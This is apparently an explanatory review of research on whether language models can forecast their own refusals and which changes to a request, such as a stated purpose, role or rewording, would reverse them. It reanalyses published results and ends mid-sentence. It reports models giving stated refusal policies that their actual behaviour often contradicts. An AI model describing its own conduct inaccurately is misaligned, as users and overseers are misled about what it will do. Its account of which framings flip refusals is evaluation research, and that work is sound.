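# Can language models predict which changes to a request would alter their refusal?

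## What a model is asked to predict, and how its answer is checked

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a request. Developers train these models to decline some requests, mostly ones that could help somebody do harm. A response that declines all or part of a request is a refusal. Many requests are borderline, and a model may help with one phrasing and decline another. A user can ask the model whether it would refuse a request, then send the request to check its answer. The model's prediction of its own response is called a self-prediction, and researchers have begun to measure how accurate self-predictions are.

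Take a request for instructions on opening a pin-tumbler lock, the kind on many front doors, without its key. Hobbyists and locksmiths want to know this, and so do burglars. Here are four variants, each with one change:

- the asker adds that they have locked themselves out of their own flat (purpose);
- a line at the top of the conversation states that the user is an apprentice locksmith (role);
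- the asker wants to know how the pins work in general, without the steps (detail);
- the asker puts the same question in other words (wording).

A reversal occurs when a model refuses one version of a request and answers another. Experimenters give models three related tasks. In a refusal forecast, the model sees one request and predicts whether it will refuse. In a reversal forecast, it sees a request and a stated change, and predicts whether the change would reverse its decision. For a self-generated counterfactual, the model itself edits a request into one it would have treated differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such edits by how often they flip the decision and how close they stay to the original text. Both scores matter, because a model could flip its decision by replacing the lock question with a request for a cake recipe, but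 that edit would not explain the original decision.

Variants like these sometimes change whether real models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies refusals of harmless requests under different stated personas and paraphrases. Several of the models it tested refused more often when the prompt did not press them for an answer. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's stated role. In one prompt the user is described as helping to run a children's homework club, and in another as a certified sex-education teacher.

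Asking a model about such changes tests its stated reason for refusing, because that reason implies predictions. If the model declines the lock request because it cannot tell who owns the lock, it should be more likely to help the locked-out tenant but no more likely to answer the reworded question. If the rewording matters and ownership doesn't, the stated reason was wrong or at best incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of many kinds of behaviour this way. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it, which implies that neutral names should prevent the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 tries.

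Published policy is a poor substitute for such tests. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors judgement in context over strict rules and acknowledges that this makes behavior somewhat less predictable. The apprentice locksmith can't use a document like this to predict whether a model will answer.

### Collecting the response

The forecast and the response have to come from separate conversations. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) shows the model a request and asks whether it will refuse, how confident it is from 1 to 5, and how harmful the request is from 1 to 5. Gondil then sends the request alone in a new conversation and checks the forecast against the response. In a shared conversation, a model that had just written that it would refuse would naturally continue by refusing, so the forecast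 would help cause the refusal it predicted. The question about harm could also affect the response, by suggesting that the request is dangerous before the model is asked to answer it.

The model must make its prediction without seeing its response, and respond without seeing its prediction. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to act as they describe themselves, samples descriptions and responses separately in this way. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) takes two further precautions. It asks only for a property of the response, because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. Whether a reply is a refusal is such a property. It also does not let the model reason in writing before predicting, which prevents the model from drafting a reply and reading the answer from it.

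Tests of reversal forecasts also differ in whether the model sees its original reply. Karvonen and colleagues ask for the forecast in a follow-up turn after that reply, so only the response to the edited prompt is unknown. Guo and colleagues instead place the request inside a question about how the answer would change without a given cue, such as the line that states the user's role. Scores from the two formats are not directly comparable, because a model that can see that it refused the lock request already knows one of the two responses being compared.

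A single response is weak evidence of what a model does, because models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. When the comparison was limited to five responses at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen leaves open whether larger models vary as much.

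The problem is worse for reversals because they depend on two responses, either of which can vary by chance. Suppose a model refuses the lock request 10% of the time with either wording. One try with each wording will still show a "reversal" 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the refusal rate is 50%, half of all comparisons will show a spurious reversal.

Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by sampling 30 responses to each prompt and comparing rates. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moves the rate by 15 or less. The lower limit could not be much stricter with 30 responses, because the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of roughly 13 points when the behaviour occurs half the time. They use no test questions about edits that fall between the limits. This keeps the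 labels clean but removes edits with intermediate effects, which may be common near the line between refusing and helping.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose the model replies to the lock request that it cannot help with opening other people's locks, and then explains in full how to do it. Classification schemes differ on whether this is a refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. So does *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), because the model has produced the harmful material. But the classification prompt in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) classifies a reply as a partial refusal if it first refuses and then answers, and Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals together with full ones. Under those two rules combined, the lock reply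 is a refusal. A forecast of "I will refuse" would therefore be wrong under the first two papers' rule and right under the combined rules, even though the reply is the same.

The papers agree more about replies that respond to a request without giving the help it asks for. A reply that only suggests calling a locksmith is a refusal under both *SomaliBench Eval* and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also treats an answer that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable specifics as a refusal. It has a third label, "ambiguous", for replies that only ask for clarification of a harmless but vague prompt. This is probably the closest rule for a model that answers the lock question by asking whose lock it is.

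How partial answers are labeled has a large effect on the results. In Larsen's data, 24.9% of requests changed label across samples when partial answers formed their own class, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. For the Claude and GPT models that Gondil tested, counting only full refusals as refusals changed forecast accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points.

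The labels usually come from another language model that acts as judge. When the judge mislabels a response, a correct prediction can be scored as wrong. In Larsen's study, two judges given the same 35,005 responses agreed on 89.1% of them. They disagreed most often over replies that one called a refusal and the other a partial answer. Larsen also found cases in which the same judge gave different labels to identical texts. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge declined to grade 34 of 800 responses, so people had to label those by hand.

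Objecting to a request is different from refusing it. A model that states misgivings about lock-picking and then gives every step has complied. A model can also refuse without giving its reasons. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic allows Claude to do this as a "transparent conscientious objector", provided it is open about not helping with all or part of the task. Experiments on refusal therefore miss some of what a user might want to know. If the apprentice's badge makes the model drop its misgivings, but the model gives the instructions with or without the badge, a forecast of reversals would not cover that change.

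### Why accuracy misleads

High accuracy in predicting refusals does not guarantee equally high accuracy in predicting reversals. As an invented example, suppose a model forecasts its refusals correctly 90% of the time. If its forecasts for the lock request and the locksmith variant differ, they imply that the change matters; if they agree, they imply that it does not. Because there are only two possible outcomes for each request, this implied prediction is right when both forecasts are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, that happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

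If 10 of 100 changes cause a reversal, a model that is right 82% of the time on both kinds of change will catch about 8 of the 10. It will also raise about 16 false alarms among the other 90, so only about one in three of the reversals it predicts will be real. A model that always predicts "no change" will score 90%, eight points higher, without finding any reversals.

That 90% is the base-rate baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues count a self-prediction as a failure if it does not beat this baseline. The baseline may well be high for reversals, since most small changes to most requests don't affect whether the model refuses.

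The assumption of independent errors may not hold, because a request and its variant share most of their words and a model will tend to misjudge both in the same way. In the extreme case, a model ignores the change and gives the same forecast for both versions. If it is right about all 90 pairs in which the response stays the same, it makes 180 correct forecasts. In each of the other 10 pairs the response changes, so the model is right once and wrong once, which brings the total to 190 out of 200. This model has 95% accuracy on refusal forecasts, higher than the one above, but it cannot detect any reversals.

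In Guo and colleagues' refusal data, a stated role almost never makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, so rare reversals are a practical problem too. They report separate F1 scores for "change" and "unchanged". F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted cases that are real and the share of real cases that the model predicts. A model that always answers "unchanged" gets an F1 of zero for "change". The invented model with 82% accuracy would get about 0.48, so this measure ranks the two correctly.

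### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Accuracy also mixes up two ways of going wrong. A forecaster may be unable to tell the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, or it may tell them apart well and still say "refuse" too readily. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no detection tasks, separates the two, and Gondil applies it to refusals. The hit rate $H$ is the share of refused requests for which the model forecast a refusal. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it also forecast a refusal. Sensitivity and bias (the criterion) are then

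$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, with $z(0.5) = 0$. A $d'$ of zero means that the forecasts do not separate refusals from compliance at all. A negative $c$ means a lean towards forecasting refusal, a positive $c$ a lean towards forecasting compliance.

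Two hypothetical forecasters illustrate the difference. Each predicts its own responses to 100 requests, of which it will refuse 50 and answer 50. The first has 45 hits and 5 false alarms, which gives $d'$ = 2.56, $c$ = 0 and 90% accuracy. The second has 49 hits and 16 false alarms. Its $d'$ is 2.52, so it distinguishes the two kinds of request about as well as the first. But it is biased towards predicting refusal ($c$ = −0.79), which lowers its accuracy to 83%.

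For reversal forecasts the formulas stay the same, with "the change causes a reversal" as the event to detect. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite, so Gondil adds 0.5 to each count of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total. When the groups are very unequal in size, this correction creates apparent sensitivity where there is none. For example, a model that always says "no change", tested on 10 reversals and 90 non-reversals, gets corrected rates of 0.5/11 and 0.5/91 and a $d'$ of about 0.85, even though it does not distinguish the two groups at all. Reports of $d'$ for rare reversals should therefore include the raw counts.

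Calibration concerns confidence. A model is well calibrated if, among the forecasts it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% prove right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ forecasts into groups by stated confidence, and for each group $b$ of size $n_b$ it takes the gap between the share that proved right and the average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

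If a model makes 60 forecasts at 95% confidence and gets 57 right, there is no gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If it makes another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 22 right, the gap for that group is 15 points, and the calibration error over all 100 forecasts is 0.06. (These numbers are invented too.) If the model states its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, someone must first assign a probability to each step, and the calibration error depends on that choice.

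Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can tell which changes would reverse its decision. If 10% of changes cause a reversal, a model that always predicts "no change" with 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Binder and colleagues use the word in a stricter sense that applies to each prompt. They sample 20 responses to a prompt and compare their distribution with that of the model's forecasts. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. By this standard, a model that refuses the lock request in 6 of 20 tries should predict a 30% chance of refusal, and a confident "no" is a mistake even though it would usually be right.

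### Another model as the yardstick

A model could pass all of these tests, beating the baseline with a high $d'$ and well-calibrated confidence, without using any information specific to itself. Most people could guess that a chat assistant will decline to help build a bomb and agree to help with a cake. A model trained on a lot of text about chat assistants can make the same prediction about itself or any other model.

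A model's prediction about itself could differ from an outside observer's if the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an observer with the same evidence cannot. Models could conceivably have such access, because the network that forecasts the response to the lock request is the same network that would write it. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as a mechanism, in which the model internally computes its likely response and uses that to predict the property in question before writing anything.

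To test for privileged access, the researchers use cross-prediction, in which one model forecasts another's responses. They further train a model, M1, on examples of its own behaviour, and a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Both models then forecast how M1 will respond on tasks that neither saw in that training. If the forecasts rest on the examples alone, M1 should have no consistent advantage. M1 might still do better because it is the more able model, so the researchers repeat the test with the roles exchanged.

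Without matched training, M2 might do worse than M1 simply because it has seen less of M1's behavior. Researchers disagree about how much else a test must rule out before it shows privileged access. But the comparison does separate that question from raw accuracy. If a model predicts 95% of its refusals and a well-matched outsider also gets 95%, the model has shown no privileged access. It may have shown some if it gets only 60% on a harder set of requests and the outsider gets 50%.

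## Forecasting a refusal and then sending the request

Gondil ran the two-step test described above on four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The models' forecasts were right between 80% and 96% of the time, but much of that accuracy comes from requests whose outcome is easy to guess. The forecasts were barely better than making the same prediction every time on requests that a model refused in one wording and answered in another. Those requests come closest to testing whether a model can predict which changes would alter its refusal.

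The test set has 300 requests on ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic has five clearly safe requests (Level 1), five edgy but harmless ones (Level 2), ten borderline ones (Level 3), five that are likely harmful (Level 4) and five that are clearly harmful (Level 5). The Level 5 requests come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Each request also has two paraphrases, which brings the total to 900 prompts per model. Llama was tested on some extra variants, for a total of 1,070.

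The forecasting prompt does not let the model reason before it answers. An automated classifier labels each reply to the request itself as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The main analysis counts both full and partial refusals as refusals.

| Model | Accuracy (95% interval) | d′ | Criterion | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% (91.3–94.7) | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
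| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% (94.4–96.9) | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% (86.8–90.9) | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% (78–83) | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

The intervals are probably too narrow if they treat the 900 forecasts as independent, because the forecasts for three wordings of one request tend to be right or wrong together.

### Rebuilding the results for Claude Sonnet 4

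The published figures do not include the base-rate baseline, but it can be calculated for Sonnet 4. The counts below are reconstructed; Gondil did not publish them.

Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and 3 misses in 900 forecasts, which gives the reported accuracy of 93.0%. Converting these counts into false-alarm and miss rates requires the number of requests it refused. The paper reports refusal rates of 57% at Level 4 and 0.3% at Level 3, which would be about 86 of 150 prompts and 1 of 300. If the model also refused all 150 Level 5 prompts and none at Levels 1 and 2, it refused 237 in total.

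| | Model refused (237) | Model answered (663) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "refuse" | 234 | 60 |
| Forecast "answer" | 3 | 603 |

The hit rate is then 98.7% and the false-alarm rate 9.0%, so d′ is 3.57 and the criterion is −0.45. With the correction for extreme rates that Gondil applies, these become 3.51 and −0.42, which match the published values. Only totals between about 230 and 240 refusals reproduce both numbers, so the table is probably close to the real one. The paper does not state which model's refusal rates it quotes. They could be either Claude model's, since Sonnet 4.5's scores also imply about 236 refusals, but not GPT-5.2's, because its 45 false alarms, 55 misses and d′ imply about 360.

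Always predicting that the model would answer would have been right 73.7% of the time for Sonnet 4 and about 60% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4's forecasts make 73% fewer errors than this baseline, and GPT-5.2's make 72% fewer. So most of the four-point gap in accuracy between the two comes from GPT-5.2 refusing more often, which makes its behavior harder to predict. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts make about 83% fewer errors than the baseline.

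A stronger baseline is to predict refusal for every prompt at Level 4 or above, without consulting the model. On the reconstructed counts, this rule makes 65 errors: the 64 Level 4 prompts that Sonnet 4 answered and the one Level 3 prompt that it refused. Its accuracy is 92.8%, against 93.0% for Sonnet 4's own forecasts. The cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and the assumption about Levels 1, 2 and 5 slightly favours the rule, but a cut-off at Level 5 would still score about 90%. Anyone who can grade requests for harm as Gondil did could therefore forecast Sonnet 4's refusals about as accurately as Sonnet 4 can.

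The paper presents its results as evidence of "introspective awareness", but it didn't have another model forecast the same responses or compare the forecasts with a rule of this kind. Its results therefore can't distinguish self-knowledge from a good guess about what any chat assistant would do.

### Which requests the model misjudges

The rule and the model make the same total number of errors, but at different harm levels. At Level 4 the model made errors on 31 of 150 prompts (20.7%), where the rule makes 64. At Level 3 the model made 27 errors in 300 (9.0%), where the rule makes 1. Within Level 4, then, the model can often tell which of the "likely harmful" requests it will answer, which the harm level alone can't show. This is the experiment's best evidence that the forecasts do more than sort requests into harmful and harmless. It still isn't evidence of privileged access, since an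 outsider who read the same requests might pick out the same ones.

At Level 3, forecasting "answer" every time would have been more accurate than the model's own forecasts. The model forecast refusals for requests that it then answered.

Gondil calls it surprising that errors peak at Level 4 rather than at the "borderline" Level 3. The refusal rates make this much less surprising, and the paper gives them as part of its explanation. The model answered nearly all Level 3 requests, and only at Level 4 were refusing and answering both common. The paper adds that the models recognise Level 4 requests as harmful but refuse them less readily than they predict. Sonnet 4's errors fit this account, since 60 of its 63 are false alarms, in which it predicted a refusal but then answered. It also fits that the model's own harm rating predicts its errors better than any other feature of the request, though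 the correlation is weak (r = 0.27). A model that predicted refusals mostly from how harmful a request looks would make this kind of error.

The results by topic are harder to interpret. Gondil reports that weapons requests were hardest for all four models, with 85.6% to 91.9% accuracy, and that the Claude models were nearly perfect on hate speech (98.9% to 100%). Gondil suggests this is because training covers hate speech more explicitly, while weapons questions also come up in history and chemistry. But the paper also reports that GPT-5.2 scored 82.2% on hate speech and 84.4% on fraud, both lower than any model's weapons score. The experiment didn't measure how much training each topic received. Most models also had only 90 prompts per topic, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

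### Requests refused in one wording and answered in another

The experiment comes closest to examining reversals when it looks at requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others. Gondil groups requests by how often the model refused them: 0–20% ("safe"), 20–40% ("leaning safe"), 60–80% ("leaning harmful") and 80–100% ("harmful"). Almost no requests fell between 40% and 60%, and Gondil infers that models are rarely undecided and switch sharply from complying to refusing.

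That inference does not follow, because each request has three wordings, and if the model responds once to each, the refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The middle band would be empty even if the model chose at random whether to refuse. The paper reports one exception, a question about explosives with a rate of 50%. Three responses cannot produce that rate, so that request presumably had an even number of usable replies. Finding out whether the model is undecided would take many responses to each wording, as in Larsen's study.

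The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the accuracies in the two mixed bands. If a model refused one wording in three, always forecasting that it would answer is right two times in three.

| Accuracy of forecasts | One wording in three refused | Two wordings in three refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
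| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Best constant answer | 66.7% | 66.7% |

To beat 66.7% here, a model must give different forecasts for different wordings of one request and get the difference right. GPT-5.2 roughly ties with the constant answer. The Claude models are 8 to 12 points above it, which suggests that they have some sense of which wording will tip the decision. But each Claude model had only 32 to 38 mixed requests, or about 100 forecasts, so the gap is around two standard errors. (For Llama, with its extra variants, the constant answer may score slightly differently.)

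Gondil reports that d′ falls from 1.5–2.8 in the clear bands to 0.5–2.1 in the mixed ones, with GPT-5.2 dropping from 1.78 to 0.51. The comparison is unsound because the "safe" band contains no refusals and so has no hit rate. The correction for extreme rates substitutes 0.5/1, or 50%, whose z-score is zero, so d′ depends only on the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 was right 96.4% of the time in that band, so its false-alarm rate was 3.6%, which converts to a d′ of about 1.8, almost exactly the value reported. The "harmful" band has the same problem in reverse. The size of the fall therefore means little, but the values in the mixed bands are real measurements. They show that forecasts separate wordings of one request much less well than they separate a history question from a request for a bomb.

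The paper could have drawn more from its data about reversals. When a model refuses some of a request's three wordings and answers the rest, two of the three possible pairs of wordings have opposite outcomes. Counted this way, the outcome differed in 7% to 8% of pairs for the Claude models and 17% for GPT-5.2. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each wording seems to have received only one response. Gondil wrote the paraphrases to check consistency, not to change the decision, and does not score the forecasts by pair. None of the variants adds a purpose or a role, so the experiment doesn't cover the locked-out tenant or the apprentice locksmith.

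### Bias and the comparison between models

Sonnet 4.5 forecasts its own behaviour more accurately than Sonnet 4, but it separates refusals from compliance no better, with a d′ of 3.25 against Sonnet 4's 3.51. Sonnet 4 forecast refusal too often, while Sonnet 4.5 forecasts it slightly too rarely, with roughly 16 false alarms and 23 misses on a reconstruction like the one above. When a model answers three prompts in four, forecasting "answer" more often raises accuracy by itself. Gondil suggests, based on the higher accuracy, that newer models develop more explicit representations of their own safety policies. The d′ figures don't support this, and two models from one company are thin evidence for a trend. Anthropic has also released several newer models since.

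Llama is the paper's main example of good sensitivity undermined by bias, but its numbers are inconsistent. Its d′ and criterion imply a hit rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, which produce 80% accuracy only if Llama refused about 8% of its prompts. The accuracies by band, 68.7% for "safe" requests and 98.9% for "harmful" ones, average out to 80% only if it refused around 40%. Both sets of figures show that Llama often predicts refusals that don't happen, but how good its sensitivity is remains unclear.

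The paper makes a related mistake in explaining why Llama had the fewest mixed requests, 18. The bands depend on what the model did when it received each request, so a forecast made in a separate conversation cannot move a request from one band to another. Gondil nonetheless attributes the low count to Llama's bias, saying that most requests land in the "harmful" band because the model predicts refusal so often.

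### Full and partial refusals

These results also depend on counting partial refusals as refusals. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes and is now higher, at 79.7%. Gondil attributes this to a difference in style, because the Claude and GPT models often decline one thing and offer another, while Llama tends to refuse outright or not at all.

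The drop in accuracy amounts to 289 of GPT-5.2's 900 forecasts. A correct forecast of refusal becomes wrong under the strict definition only if the reply was a partial refusal, so at least 289 of the model's roughly 360 refusals must have been partial, leaving at most about 70 full ones. A forecaster that always predicted an answer would therefore be right at least 92% of the time under the strict definition, far above GPT-5.2's 56.8%. This makes it hard to agree with the paper's claim that its primary findings hold under both definitions.

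The question may be more at fault than the forecasts. The prompt asks whether the model will "refuse to answer this request" but does not say how to count a reply that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest, so the correct forecast for such a reply is unclear. Offering the model the classifier's four categories would have removed this ambiguity. The classifier is another weak point. Gondil checked 100 of its labels and reports complete agreement on clearly safe requests, but recommends proper human evaluation for the boundary cases, where the labels matter most.

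### Using confidence to decide what a person should check

Gondil proposes that a system rely on the forecasts made with the highest confidence and send the rest to human review. This looks workable for Sonnet 4.5, which gave the top confidence rating to 85.4% of its forecasts and was right on 98.3% of those. A reviewer would see about 131 of the 900 prompts, including 26 with wrong forecasts, which are two-thirds of all the errors.

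The scheme helps little with GPT-5.2. The model gave its top confidence rating to 87.0% of its forecasts, and a reviewer who checked only the other 117 would catch about 20 of 100 errors. Llama's confidence is misleading, because its most confident forecasts were less accurate than the rest. They were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for all its forecasts, which means the less confident ones were right about 94% of the time.

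How well this would work in real use depends on the mix of requests. A third of the test set is harmless (Levels 1 and 2) and a sixth is blatantly harmful, and confident forecasts are easy in both groups. A service whose users mostly asked Level 4 questions would send a far larger share of requests to review. Even when a forecast is confident and correct, the refusal may still be the wrong decision, as when a model reliably refuses to help the locked-out tenant.

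### Asking for the policy instead of the forecast

A user could also ask a model for its general rule and work out the forecast from that. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested four models this way on 45 categories of harm. For each category, Mittal asked the model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether framing matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. A judge model sorted the answers into rule types, and Mittal then sent harmful prompts from each category in fresh conversations.

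The models' stated rules often predicted their behaviour poorly. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B claimed to refuse without exception in 34 and 36 of the 45 categories, but their behaviour matched those rules only 26% and 21% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, claimed that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Across all rule types, the average match was 25% for Llama, 29% for DeepSeek, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 categories in which the model declined to describe its policy.

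However, these scores are a weak measure of self-knowledge. All the rule types predict refusal on the harmful prompts, because those prompts lack the professional or educational context that the models listed as exceptions. A model that refuses more will therefore score higher, whatever its stated rules. This may explain most of o4-mini's lead. It refused 94% of the harmful prompts in their original form and 75% after changes such as slang, misspelling or translation, while Llama refused 56% and 19%. Mittal also acknowledges that the questions may lead models to make firmer commitments than they otherwise would.

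Even so, the Hinduism example shows why predicting the response to a specific request should be easier than stating a general rule. "Religious proselytizing" sounds like a prohibited category in a question about safety policy, but a friendly post about Hinduism does not. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their scores can't show how much easier it is. The exceptions that models state would be more useful for testing whether they can predict what would reverse a refusal. For most categories, GPT-4.1 described conditions or framings that would change its response, and each of these is in effect a forecast that adding the context would do so. Nobody tested those forecasts by adding the context to the refused prompts.

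In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict whether a question would be difficult for them, whether they would refuse it and what associations they would produce. Models generally performed poorly. This finding covers several abilities, so it doesn't directly contradict the high accuracy on refusals described above.

### Forecasting a choice in an ethical dilemma

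Models can also be asked to predict decisions other than refusals. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) includes questions that require models to predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict decisions that, like many refusals, involve a moral judgement. They generated 750 dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to protect a friend or report a violation, and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most.

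Each model faced a dilemma under three prompts. In one it reasoned step by step and then stated a probability for each option. In another it gave probabilities immediately, a gut answer. In the third it predicted, without reasoning, the probabilities that its "future self" would state after reasoning. The researchers averaged ten runs for the outcome and ten for the forecast. They then measured how far the forecast and the gut answer were from the outcome, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

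$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. As an invented example, suppose the model gives option A 80% after reasoning, its gut answer was 50% and its forecast was 70%. The divergence is 0.19 for the gut answer and 0.03 for the forecast, so the forecast is much closer.

The gut answer is a useful control that the refusal experiments lack. If a forecast is no closer to the outcome than the gut answer, the model may have decided early and reported that decision. For GPT-5.2 the forecast was much closer on average, and Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have latent access to decisions they have not yet reasoned through. Their evidence is a chart of averages for one model. A less interesting explanation is that step-by-step reasoning may shift probabilities in a regular direction, for instance towards the middle,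 and a prompt about careful reasoning may shift them the same way. The forecast would then improve without any foresight about the particular dilemma. Asking the model to predict what another careful reasoner would conclude would help distinguish the two explanations.

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Across all the tasks in their benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them on average (p = 0.021). This is a weak test, since the best of the other models might still match a model's own forecasts. The researchers chose tasks on which models should give varied answers, so that a model could not forecast another just by answering for itself. But by their measure, the dilemma answers were the least varied, with a similarity of 0.94 between the closest two of eleven models, where 1 means identical. The measure compares the text of the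 answers, so two similar answers could still favour different options.

The researchers examined attention in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to see how the forecasting prompt changes a model's answer. At one late layer, the model's attention was spread over more of the text when it forecast its decision than when it gave a gut answer. The researchers call this "attention diffusion" and suggest that it allows a broader analysis of the dilemma. Copying the attention pattern from the forecasting run into the gut-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the change in the answer. However, the forecasting prompt is also longer, and extra text could spread attention by itself.

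In another task in the benchmark, the model sees a text it wrote and must pick which of several paraphrased prompts produced it. Scores ranged from 36% to 61%, so models often could not tell which wording had led to a response even with the response in front of them. Chance is 20% with the five candidates described in the main text and 33% with the three in the printed prompt, so the weakest models may have been close to guessing.

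### What developers report

System cards, the long reports developers publish on how they tested a model before release, would be a natural place for checks of refusal forecasts. Two recent ones, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, list no such test in their contents, though both cover how often the models refuse harmful and harmless requests. The Opus 4.8 card also describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it then does, but this concerns reasoning and action within one conversation, whereas a refusal forecast is checked in a separate one. According to the summary of the later card, Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own self-reports and repeatedly asks Anthropic to verify them against evidence of its internal states. Verifying a refusal forecast doesn't require such evidence,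 because anyone can send the request and see whether the model refuses.

According to the later card, Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate programs that look for topics such as cybersecurity. When they trigger, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. This complicates such tests, because Fable 5 could correctly predict how it would respond to a hacking question while the user gets a different response from Opus 4.8. Mittal had a similar problem with o4-mini. The cloud provider's filter blocked some prompts before the model wrote anything, and Mittal counted these as refusals.

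## Asking a model to write the change that would reverse its decision

When a model refuses a request, the user may want to know what change would get it to help. The model can answer by rewriting the request into a version it says it would have accepted. Unlike a forecast, this self-generated counterfactual requires the model to find the change as well as predict its effect. Three studies have measured how well models do this, but none of them used refusals. The models judged such things as incomes, house prices, loans and film reviews.

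A counterfactual has to be valid, which means that the edited input changes the model's decision in a fresh context. Ideally it is also minimal, which means that no smaller edit would have worked. Suppose a model refuses the lock request, and sending four edited versions gives these invented results:

| Edit to the lock request | Response in a fresh context |
|---|---|
| "a lock" becomes "my lock" | refuses |
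| the asker adds that they are locked out of their own flat | helps |
| the asker adds this, offers to show a lease and asks only how the pins work | helps |
| the asker wants a locksmith's phone number instead | helps |

If the model suggests "my lock", the edit is invalid, and a user who relies on it will get another refusal. If it suggests the phone number, the edit is valid but, like the cake recipe earlier, doesn't help explain the refusal. Of these four edits, only the sentence about being locked out shows where the model's decision changes.

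### Tasks small enough to try every input

Nobody can prove that an edit to an ordinary request is minimal, because there are endless other edits to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this by choosing tasks with few possible inputs. In one, the model uses a person's age and education to judge whether they earn more than $50,000 a year (1,920 possible inputs). In another, it uses a house's area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether the house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600). In the third, it uses a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to judge whether they have heart disease (1,936).

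The researchers collected each model's answer to every combination, so they knew exactly where its decision changes. The answers didn't need to be correct, because the test is only about what the model itself would answer. After each answer, they asked the model, in the same conversation, to revise the input so that its answer would have been the opposite. They could then look up the answer the model had given to that revised input in a separate conversation.

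They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance. For $p$ features it is the average change, with each change taken as a share of that feature's range:

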